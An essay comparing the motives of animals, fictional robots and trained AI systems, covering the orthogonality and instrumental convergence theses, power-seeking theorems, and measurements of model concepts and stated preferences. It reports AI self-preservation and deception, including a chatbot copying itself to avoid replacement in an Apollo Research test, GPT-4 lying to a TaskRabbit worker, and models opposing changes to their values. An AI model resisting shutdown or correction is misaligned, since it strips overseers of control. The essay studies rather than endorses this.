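The motives that writers give to robots and aliens differ greatly in how widely other animals share them.

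Honour has the weakest parallels in animals. Many animals care about rank, and pinyon jays can infer their rank relative to a stranger by watching it interact with birds they know. Some animals also behave better in front of an audience. Cleaner fish, for example, which eat parasites off larger fish, are less likely to bite a client while others are watching. But honour also requires shared standards that a person can live up to or betray. Ritov and colleagues note that scientists generally consider a full sense of fairness, including norms about who deserves what, to be unique to humans. Honour seems to depend on norms of the same kind.

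In a 2007 study of revenge, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let chimpanzees pull a rope that collapsed another chimpanzee's food table. The chimpanzees gained nothing by pulling it, but they did so more often when the other had stolen their food than when a human had given it to the other. This fits the finding on inequity, since they were angered by the theft rather than the unequal result. Revenge is useful to an animal that can recognise individuals and will meet them again, so a solitary octopus would have little use for it.

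Something like conquest occurs in animals that fight in groups over land. John Mitani and colleagues reported in 2010 that chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda had killed many of their neighbours over ten years and then enlarged their territory by 22%. Some ants also raid other colonies. But most animals that spread across a continent do so by breeding quickly, without any wish to rule, like the bark beetles that Berenbaum and Leskosky compared with film invaders.

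Lasting attachment to a mate has evolved many times, but it is more common in some groups than in others. About nine in ten bird species form pairs for at least a breeding season, compared with fewer than one in ten mammal species. Corvids often stay together for years, while a male octopus may have to flee his mate to avoid being eaten. In this respect crows are more like the lovers in fiction than most mammals are, though a pair bond need not involve romantic love as novels portray it.

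Curiosity is much more widespread, since almost any animal that learns can benefit from exploring, but it varies with age and danger. The biologist Bernd Heinrich found that young ravens approached nearly every new object he gave them, whereas adult ravens are usually wary of anything unfamiliar. An animal may also explore only to find food, so its curiosity can be an instrumental goal rather than a final value. But food doesn't explain what the octopuses did with the pill bottle.

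The motive to survive recurs most widely among animals, because animals that ignored every threat would leave few descendants. But natural selection favours staying alive only as far as it helps an animal's genes to spread. An octopus mother typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, and a worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a person to defend the hive.

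## Theoretical arguments: would other minds share our values?

An AI system has no ancestors that had to stay alive, so we can't infer what it would want from studies of jays and octopuses alone. Philosophers and computer scientists have asked more generally what any mind would value, and have tried to answer by reasoning about how minds form and what pursuing goals requires. Their answers seem to conflict, partly because some concern final values and others concern abilities or instrumental goals.

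### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (2nd ed., 1874), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. He reasoned that the wish to help companions is always present, whereas hunger passes and is hard to recall vividly. An animal that could remember its past would keep noticing times when it had followed a brief impulse at the expense of a lasting one, and would feel something like remorse. Language would then let the group express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them.

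Darwin expected other intelligent social animals to have a sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. If people grew up in exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would regard killing their brothers as a sacred duty, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin answered that humans had often done it by killing infant girls. Sidgwick's objection deserved a fuller answer, because it suggests that reflection might bring different consciences closer together. Many human societies have given up infanticide, and moral argument may have helped. But those arguments could appeal to human sympathies, whereas a reflective bee would start from the sympathies of bees.

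Darwin's argument also applies only to social animals. An octopus with a human intellect and no interest in company might never develop a conscience.

### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected them to find many divisions, and proposed describing minds by what they can and can't do, such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that the space includes Earth's animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

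In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many. That alone shows little about their values, because infinitely many minds could all be kind and differ only in their favourite number. A large space of possible minds does make it fairly safe to claim that at least one lacks a given trait, but we can't infer from this which minds people will build.

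Nick Bostrom applied the idea to values in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem to us very different from each other but would be close neighbours among all possible minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

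Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and much of his argument depends on this definition. He argues that a machine could plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires, in reply to the objection that a truly intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. We might call him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

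Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is possible. It refutes the assumption that a clever AI must be kind, but it doesn't show how likely an unkind one is.

Bostrom does make a bolder claim about likelihood. He expects an alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, because it evolved, whereas an AI need not care about any of them. He adds that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing a goal directly into a machine. It is less convincing for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and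 so seem unlikely to end up with such a narrow goal.

### Would aliens reach the same ideas?

The main argument for convergence is that all minds have to solve some of the same problems. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could talk to intelligent aliens if they wanted to cooperate. He reasons that aliens would have limited space, time and materials, as we do. They would therefore need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to break hard problems into easier ones, and to remember what had worked.

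Minsky also argued that the simplest useful ideas have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined a few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a primitive form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind searching through simple processes would find ordinary arithmetic long before it found anything merely similar.

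Arithmetic is also very hard to alter. Someone who tries to remove the number 4 has to decide what 2 plus 2 makes. If the answer is 5, then 5 becomes an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Once arithmetic is consistent again, the numbers have the same properties as before, only with new names.

Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and they concern concepts and abilities more than final values. A human and an alien could agree about arithmetic and still have different goals. Minsky also expects his principle to fail for complicated things, because these can vary in many ways. Human values are complicated, so even if the principle applies to values, it gives us little reason to expect other minds to share ours. He allows that aliens who had advanced far beyond us might care about things we couldn't sympathise with.

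In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection shapes complex life on any planet, so alien animals would face familiar pressures to find food, escape predators and cooperate when it benefits them. This is a better guide to alien motives than Minsky's argument because selection acts on what animals want as well as on what they can do. But it applies directly only to minds that evolved, and even those could differ widely, since selection on Earth has produced both crows that stay with a mate for years and octopuses that sometimes eat their mates.

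### Why most goals favour staying on

An AI with very strange final values might still share some of our instrumental goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed a similar idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

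As a small example of the argument, suppose an AI can either be shut down or stay on and do one of three things: sort books, paint a fence or count sand. Each of these four outcomes has a utility, a number for how much the AI values it, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Exact ties have zero probability and all four utilities are drawn the same way, so each outcome has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. There is therefore a 3 in 4 chance that the best outcome requires the AI to stay on.

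Listing the possible rankings gives the same answer, since shutdown comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways to rank four outcomes. If staying on makes *n* outcomes possible and shutdown remains a single outcome, the chance that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 99% when *n* is 100. The AI in this example stays on because most of the things it might want require it to be running, not because it fears death.

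Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result for agents that always choose the best available action. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by the average value of the best result an agent can reach. In the example, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the three other outcomes is worth 0.75. They argue that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, where some actions keep more options open than others. They are responding to the suspicion, which they attribute to LeCun and Zador among others, that people worry about power-seeking only because they anthropomorphise AI.

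The agent doesn't have to choose perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the video game *Pac-Man*, in which the player eats fruit and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man values death at 10, a cherry at 5 and an apple at 0, he walks into a ghost. If we swap the value of death with that of either fruit, he stays alive. Every set of values that favours death therefore has two rearrangements that favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli show that a similar counting argument applies to any decision-maker that such swaps can redirect, including some very crude ones.

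This argument predicts a different kind of interest in survival from an animal's. Bostrom points out that a program able to copy itself may not care whether a particular copy continues, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. If an identical copy were about to take over its work, an AI that valued survival only as a means would have no reason to object to being deleted, while one with a humanlike fear of death would still resist.

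The other instrumental goals also have exceptions. Intelligence is useful only while there are problems to solve. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. However, a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. A machine whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck the count, if checking had no drawback and no other action would serve its goal better.

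### When training chooses the values

The figure of three in four depends on drawing the utilities at random, and developers don't choose an AI's values that way. Suppose training reliably gives shutdown a utility of 0.95 and leaves the other three random. Shutdown is then best whenever all three fall below 0.95, which has a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so staying on is best only about 14% of the time. If an AI instead learned in training to value only finished tasks, it might rank shutdown last, and staying on would then always be best.

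The draws also have to be independent. If the AI values sorting books, painting the fence and counting sand equally, they amount to one draw instead of three, and the odds are even. The example counts shutdown as a single outcome, but an AI that cared about the world after its shutdown might distinguish between a better machine replacing it, a worse one replacing it and nobody continuing its work. With three outcomes on each side, the odds would be even again.

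Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of an action depends on one's prior beliefs about the agent's goals. Their theorem counts rearrangements of those goals but doesn't predict which arrangement a developer will produce. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a case their result doesn't cover, a "stubborn" decision-maker that chooses death whatever its settings. Developers who trained an AI to accept shutdown regardless of its other goals would be trying to build something like this.

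*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 extension by Krakovna and Kramar that applies the theory to trained agents. They considered the set of goals compatible with what an agent learned in training, and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner himself has argued that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming what the system pursues. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Measuring their preferences can do more to answer that question than another theorem could.

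### Are the survival stories about us?

The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* argues that tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. One example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 needed to solve a captcha, hired a human through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, claiming to have poor eyesight. Harari leaves out that researchers had told the model to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account and a false name.

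The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that it was about to be replaced. According to the essay, this story matches an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, though Hinton says he relied on a document from Anthropic. Apollo's researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and given it an email that explained why the company planned to replace it and how it could copy itself.

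These details undermine Hinton's conclusion that such systems "want to survive like we do", but the experiment is still a fair illustration of instrumental convergence. The researchers gave the chatbot a goal about energy, and it copied itself to serve that goal, though the email made the opportunity hard to miss. When the essay's author questioned him, Hinton gave the instrumental argument himself, saying that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve its goals.

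Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies in the essay that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching you a coffee doesn't try to accumulate the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop them. Her example works well against the extreme versions of the argument, because people have many other values and a coffee isn't worth much trouble. It works less well against the modest version, because the person will presumably look before crossing the road. But people would do that without the coffee too, because they value their lives for their own sake, so human behaviour is a poor test of what a machine without that value would do.

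Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, objects that models of rational agents are themselves anthropomorphic, because people invented them as idealised humans. On this view, the theorems don't assume that machines fear death, but they still assume that a machine is a single agent with a ranking of outcomes. That assumption fits an AI agent working towards one goal for days better than it fits a chatbot answering a question.

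The essay's most fundamental objection comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. A living cell has to take in matter to rebuild itself while keeping a boundary from its surroundings. Some things are good or bad for the cell because it could fall apart. A language model's words don't affect whether the model holds together, so on his account nothing matters to it. A machine that did care would put its own existence first, and might ask to postpone a job because it was overheating. Jaeger (2023) takes a similar view and considers true agency extremely unlikely to emerge in artificial systems.

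The essay's inference that self-preservation must be the core goal rather than a subgoal doesn't follow. Di Paolo may be right about what a machine would need in order to care about its existence for its own sake, but the instrumental argument requires only a machine that selects actions by their results. A chess program, for example, protects its king without caring about anything. The essay is right, however, that none of this would give a machine a humanlike dread of death.

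### Evolved minds and imitations

Much of the evidence about what AI systems want comes from what they write, and how far we can trust it depends on where the system came from. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) make this point about consciousness in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. If aliens arrived in a spaceship and communicated and cooperated in complex ways, they think we should assume by default that the aliens were conscious. They suppose that such behaviour has evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, and argue that we would be inexplicably lucky if only humans were conscious.

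They don't extend this default to machines that people design to mimic the outward signs of consciousness for an audience. When such a robot greets you warmly, its designers' intentions already explain the greeting. Two beings could therefore behave with equal sophistication and still deserve different default assumptions.

Schwitzgebel and Pober don't discuss values, but some of their reasoning applies to them. An evolved alien that shared its food with a stranger would give us some evidence of generosity, because nobody had built it to seem generous to humans. A language model's kind words are weaker evidence of kind values, because it learned to write about generosity from human writing and developers then rewarded the answers that people preferred.

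However, imitation can sometimes produce the thing it imitates. An AI that did what an honest person would do in every situation would be honest in the sense that matters most to its users, even though copying the signs of consciousness may not make anything conscious. But it is hard to find out whether an AI would still act as an honest person would in situations that nobody has tested.

The evidence from animals therefore applies only partly to AI. Zador and LeCun were right that AI systems didn't inherit a survival instinct through natural selection, but they could acquire something similar in two other ways. Staying on may help a system achieve another goal, and a language model could learn the motive from human writing, which is full of characters and real people who don't want to die. It could also learn motives that are rare in other animals, such as honour and a full sense of fairness.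 In this respect, a machine trained on human writing might have more humanlike values than an intelligent octopus.

An AI could share our values without working internally as we do, and it could cause problems whether or not its inner workings resembled ours. If it worked much as humans do, its developers could run thousands of copies, speed them up and let them share ideas, so it might soon become far more capable than any person. If it worked very differently, people couldn't understand it by consulting their own minds, which is how Yudkowsky thinks we understand one another. They could learn its habits by observing it, but those habits might change in unfamiliar circumstances. A real system could also resemble us in some of its workings and not in others.

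### Alien motives and safe ones

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that AI values will be alien and that the result will be catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
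2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, they will end up with an almost worthless world.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which values are possible, whereas the first step is the claim that training will produce strange ones. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who spread their genes but produced people who care about many other things and use contraception.

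Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, doubts the comparison. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. But a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness during pretraining, well before it reaches its final form. Carlsmith thinks that having these concepts early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives, although a model can understand honesty without being honest.

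He also points out that fairly basic post-training has produced good behaviour in AI systems, and that this behaviour often extends to new situations. AI systems have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but in his view mostly for reasons that humans can recognise, such as completing a task or being helpful. He complains that people worried about AI treat strange incidents as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them, and he describes some of their written reasoning as creepy.

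Carlsmith mainly disputes that alien motives would be fatal. He accepts that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if people let it reshape the whole future without correction. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to deceive people or take power. An AI's motives for refusing wouldn't have to be humanlike, as long as it refused every time. An AI that behaved well from alien motives would resemble neither WALL-E nor Skynet.

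He compares it to image-recognition programs. Small changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool these programs, which suggests that the programs don't recognise cats quite as we do. They are still reliable enough for many practical uses. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone can usually correct a mislabelled cat, whereas a powerful AI that made one bad decision might prevent anyone from correcting it.

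Carlsmith acknowledges that alien motives would make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but if people ever have to try it, he wants them to switch to something safer as quickly as they can.

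## Measurements of trained AI systems: humanlike or alien?

Researchers can partly check Carlsmith's suspicion that the motives of current AI systems would look very strange. They can ask a language model millions of questions and record the activity inside it while it answers. So far they have measured how models sort everyday objects, how they do sums and which outcomes they say they prefer. Models may turn out humanlike in some of these respects and alien in others, since a mind could have familiar concepts but alien inner workings, and its values could be either.

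Fiction has long included machines that are literal, unemotional and very good at calculation. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, does sums instantly, misunderstands idioms and spends years trying to understand jokes. Someone who expected real AI to resemble Data would expect measurements to show a poor grasp of everyday meanings, orderly step-by-step reasoning and few preferences.

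### How models sort everyday objects

One way to study a mind's concepts is to present three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and ask which is the odd one out. A person who picks the lion is probably thinking about what is alive, while one who picks the banjo may be thinking about what moves. Millions of these answers together reveal which properties matter most.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared how two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and 12,340 people answered these questions, which covered 1,854 objects. Each model answered about 4.7 million questions, and the people together answered a similar number. A statistical method scored every object on 66 dimensions, such as how closely it relates to food, using the scores that best predicted the choices. Thirty-eight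 of the 66 dimensions matched across the people and both models, though the paper counted even a weak correlation, above 0.2, as a match. At a cut-off of 0.4, ChatGPT had 31 dimensions that matched a human one, and Gemini had 42.

People relied more on how things look. They had dimensions for red, white and tubular objects, which ChatGPT lacked. ChatGPT drew finer distinctions between types of thing, separating frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals. But it was given only short descriptions of the objects, whereas people saw photographs. Someone who had only read a definition of a fire engine might not think of red either. Gemini was given the photographs and had dimensions for some shapes, but still none for particular colours. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a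 similar gap for about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory or movement-related features.

Both models that Du and colleagues tested are now old. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 77 open models, collecting 35,000 judgements about 128 objects from each. The best predictor of agreement with people was instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The number of adjustable settings in a model mattered much less once the researchers accounted for its other features. They got similar results with 213 words for emotions, so instruction tuning also seems to make a model sort emotions more as people do, whether or not the model has emotions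 itself.

More capable models were not reliably more humanlike. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests. FastText, a far simpler program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, matched people's judgments surprisingly well. A system apparently needs little intelligence to sort objects roughly as people do, because human writing already contains much of the pattern.

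### Do different models arrive at the same picture?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design or training data. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare an image model with a text model by checking whether photographs with similar representations in the first have captions with similar representations in the second. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models matched vision models more closely. If the hypothesis holds, greater intelligence may lead minds to develop similar concepts, as Minsky expected.

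*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more alike by chance. Using longer lists of numbers to represent each input produces spurious similarity when there are too few examples to compare. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives models with more layers more chances to score well.

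To correct for this, Gröger and her colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their photographs and measure the similarity again, many times. This gives a threshold, τ, that chance alone rarely exceeds. If the real score is *s* and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 is corrected to only 0.2.

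They applied the method to 204 pairings of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. One measure compares the overall arrangement of the images with that of the captions. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance barely affects this second measure, since two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours (10 out of 1,023). The models increasingly agree on which items are close together, such as a dog and a wolf, but not on how far apart dissimilar items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, also explain that tests of the hypothesis can give different results because they use different criteria for a match.

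Models with similar representations may still use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems, dividing each model's layers at the point where its internal activity first predicts whether it will answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 out of 1 before that point and 0.274 after it. Untrained models scored 0.864 across the network, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so the way engineers build the models accounts for much of the similarity. The study used one of the measures that Gröger and her colleagues found to be inflated, which makes the high scores less trustworthy than the drop.

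Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong in science and questions about common misconceptions, but in mathematics they were more alike on problems that most got right. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This resembles Minsky's argument that arithmetic has no close alternatives, but Usama and Chang proposed their explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested separately.

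### Adding 36 and 59

If you ask Anthropic's model Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method, in which you add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a different method inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere in the nineties, while another works out that the last digit is 5, and the two combine to give 95.

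Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them. Its description therefore makes its thinking sound more humanlike than it is. Someone who believed that description would be anthropomorphising Claude, even if films had never influenced them. But people also give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer, so a mismatch between explanation and process is not unique to machines.

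Other parts of Claude's inner workings look more familiar. When writing a rhyming couplet, Claude chose the word "rabbit" before starting the second line and then wrote the line to end with it, as many poets do. When the researchers suppressed the idea of a rabbit, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same internal features for smallness and opposites became active whether a question was in English, French or Chinese. These are a few examples from one model. Even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, and the tools may create some of the patterns that researchers see.

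Millière and Rathkopf offer a way to decide whether an unfamiliar method counts as real addition. A general method would count even if no human used it, but a table of memorised sums would not, because it has no answer for a sum that is missing from the table. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a general method because it differs from ours.

They also answer the objection that human thinking must be the right standard for systems that learn from human writing. They accept human thinking as a place to start looking, but not as a condition that a system has to meet. Claude's arithmetic supports their position, because Claude learned from human writing and still developed a method that it doesn't describe when asked.

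A model's failures can also be misleading. In one experiment, people who had received instructions and practice did better on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses than language models that had received neither. Millière and Rathkopf report that when another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) draws the same lesson from animal research. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden treat until researchers realised that the container used to move it was distracting the dogs. The opposite danger is crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, as with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the 1900s but was responding to cues his owner unknowingly gave.

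### The literal, calculating machine

Early chatbots built on language models had almost the reverse of Data's strengths. They could explain an idiom or write passable verse, but they made mistakes in long sums. Voudouris and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to the way models process text. A model receives common groups of characters as single units, so "100" may be one symbol rather than three digits, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward.

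In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), the writer James Yu scored well-known stories on how closely they anticipated how people built AI, what it could do and how they used it. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first, with 65 points. Its characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures, then struggle to pay for their upkeep when the company that made them collapses.

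Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) came fourth. Its computer, Mike, can handle engineering on the Moon but can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny. Two people grade jokes from his files so that he can work out the rule, which Yu compares to training AI on human feedback. Yu thinks Mike's uneven abilities resemble real AI more than the well-rounded intellects of most science fiction do. None of the top five stories earned a point for showing AI making research discoveries, though readers might have expected that of fiction's great calculators. AI agents now make such discoveries in mathematics.

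The ranking is one writer's judgement, and none of its criteria concerns the machine's goals. *Avogadro Corp* (2011), in fifth place, features an email-writing program that gathers computing power to protect its own future. The book scores highly for the program's training data and the business setting, and would have scored the same if the program had not resisted being switched off.

### What models say they prefer

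In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the values of 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

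Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A model has coherent preferences, in this sense, if one set of utilities predicts most of its choices.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, the chance of such a cycle was below 1%. Preferences also became more alike as models got larger, even across model families.

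Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the utility of *N* lives from each country. If *a* is the same for two countries, their values of *b* need to differ by only 2.3 times *a* to give a rate of ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. When a model barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred, *a* is small, so a slight preference for one country produces a very large exchange rate. The calculation is therefore better evidence of which lives the model favours than of how strongly it favours them.

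Disturbing values can still be humanlike. Many people care more about some nationalities than others, and most care more about themselves than about a stranger. GPT-4o also discounted delayed rewards much as people do, at a rate that falls as the delay gets longer. These preferences don't resemble those of Bostrom's hypothetical machine, whose only goal is to count sand.

The preferences don't closely resemble Skynet's either. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which they gained power by force. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed in future, and preserving one's values is one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. A model that acted on this preference would be hard to correct, even if its values were humanlike. Further training doesn't always strengthen such tendencies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, acting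 as a judge, found signs of instrumental convergence in an open model in 27 of 76 cases before reinforcement learning and in 17 afterwards.

### Do the stated preferences matter?

A coherent ranking doesn't show that a model cares about the outcomes. A film critic can rate films consistently without trying to get any of them made. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this with seven newer models. A single ranking for each subject predicted about 94% of the choices that weren't used to fit it. But the preferences did not affect the quality of the models' work, whereas a person usually tries harder to get something they badly want.

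Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. When they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond choosing between A and B. But the models were still only answering questions, and their answers had no consequences for them.

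Answers can also depend on wording. In the trolley problem, you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines an experiment that asked models to answer yes or no to "Should I pull the lever?" A request for advice can trigger a safety refusal or encourage a model to please the user, and neither response has much to do with its moral views. With a reworded question, GPT-4o chose to save the larger number 99–100% of the time, like the other three OpenAI models tested. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by varying the order and framing of their questions, but researchers who use a single prompt can easily mistake a reaction to the wording for a value.

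If Marks and colleagues are right to separate the Assistant character from the network that generates its text, even consistent answers in these experiments reflect the character's stated preferences. They can't establish whether the network has any aims of its own.

### Learning from the same library

The growing agreement between models is not clear evidence of value convergence, the tendency of separately formed minds to end up with similar final values, because language models are not formed separately in the way that jays and cuttlefish were. They learn from many of the same websites and books, which could give them the same preferences even if intelligence has no tendency to produce any particular values. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes the agreement.

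Models also agree on questions that intelligence can't settle, so their agreement isn't always evidence that advanced minds converge. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models' answers to questions that have many equally good one-word answers. When models chose a tree, they chose "oak" 95% of the time. When they chose a condiment other than ketchup, they chose "mustard" 91% of the time. The models' answers were less varied than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where the researchers could compare them.

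Post-training seems to add to the effect. The models most similar to the rest were heavily post-trained assistants from major companies, while those with light post-training or unusual personas differed most. A shared preference could therefore come from human writing, from companies' similar ideas of how an assistant should behave, or from both.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the influence of shared data directly. They trained pairs of small models and controlled the proportion of training examples each pair shared. Pairs that shared more examples generally had more similar representations. In another experiment, both models saw the same images of coloured shapes and digits but learned to label different properties, such as the shape or the digit. Their representations were more similar when their tasks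 were more similar, so shared data is not the only cause.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* examines 162 models and finds that many of the dimensions they use to represent objects recur across models. No single factor among training data, design and training objective explained this on its own. The recurring dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than dimensions peculiar to one model, with 42% correct compared with 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The visible world may push different systems towards some of the same concepts. That would be a reason to expect another mind to recognise animals, but it would not be evidence that it would treat them kindly.

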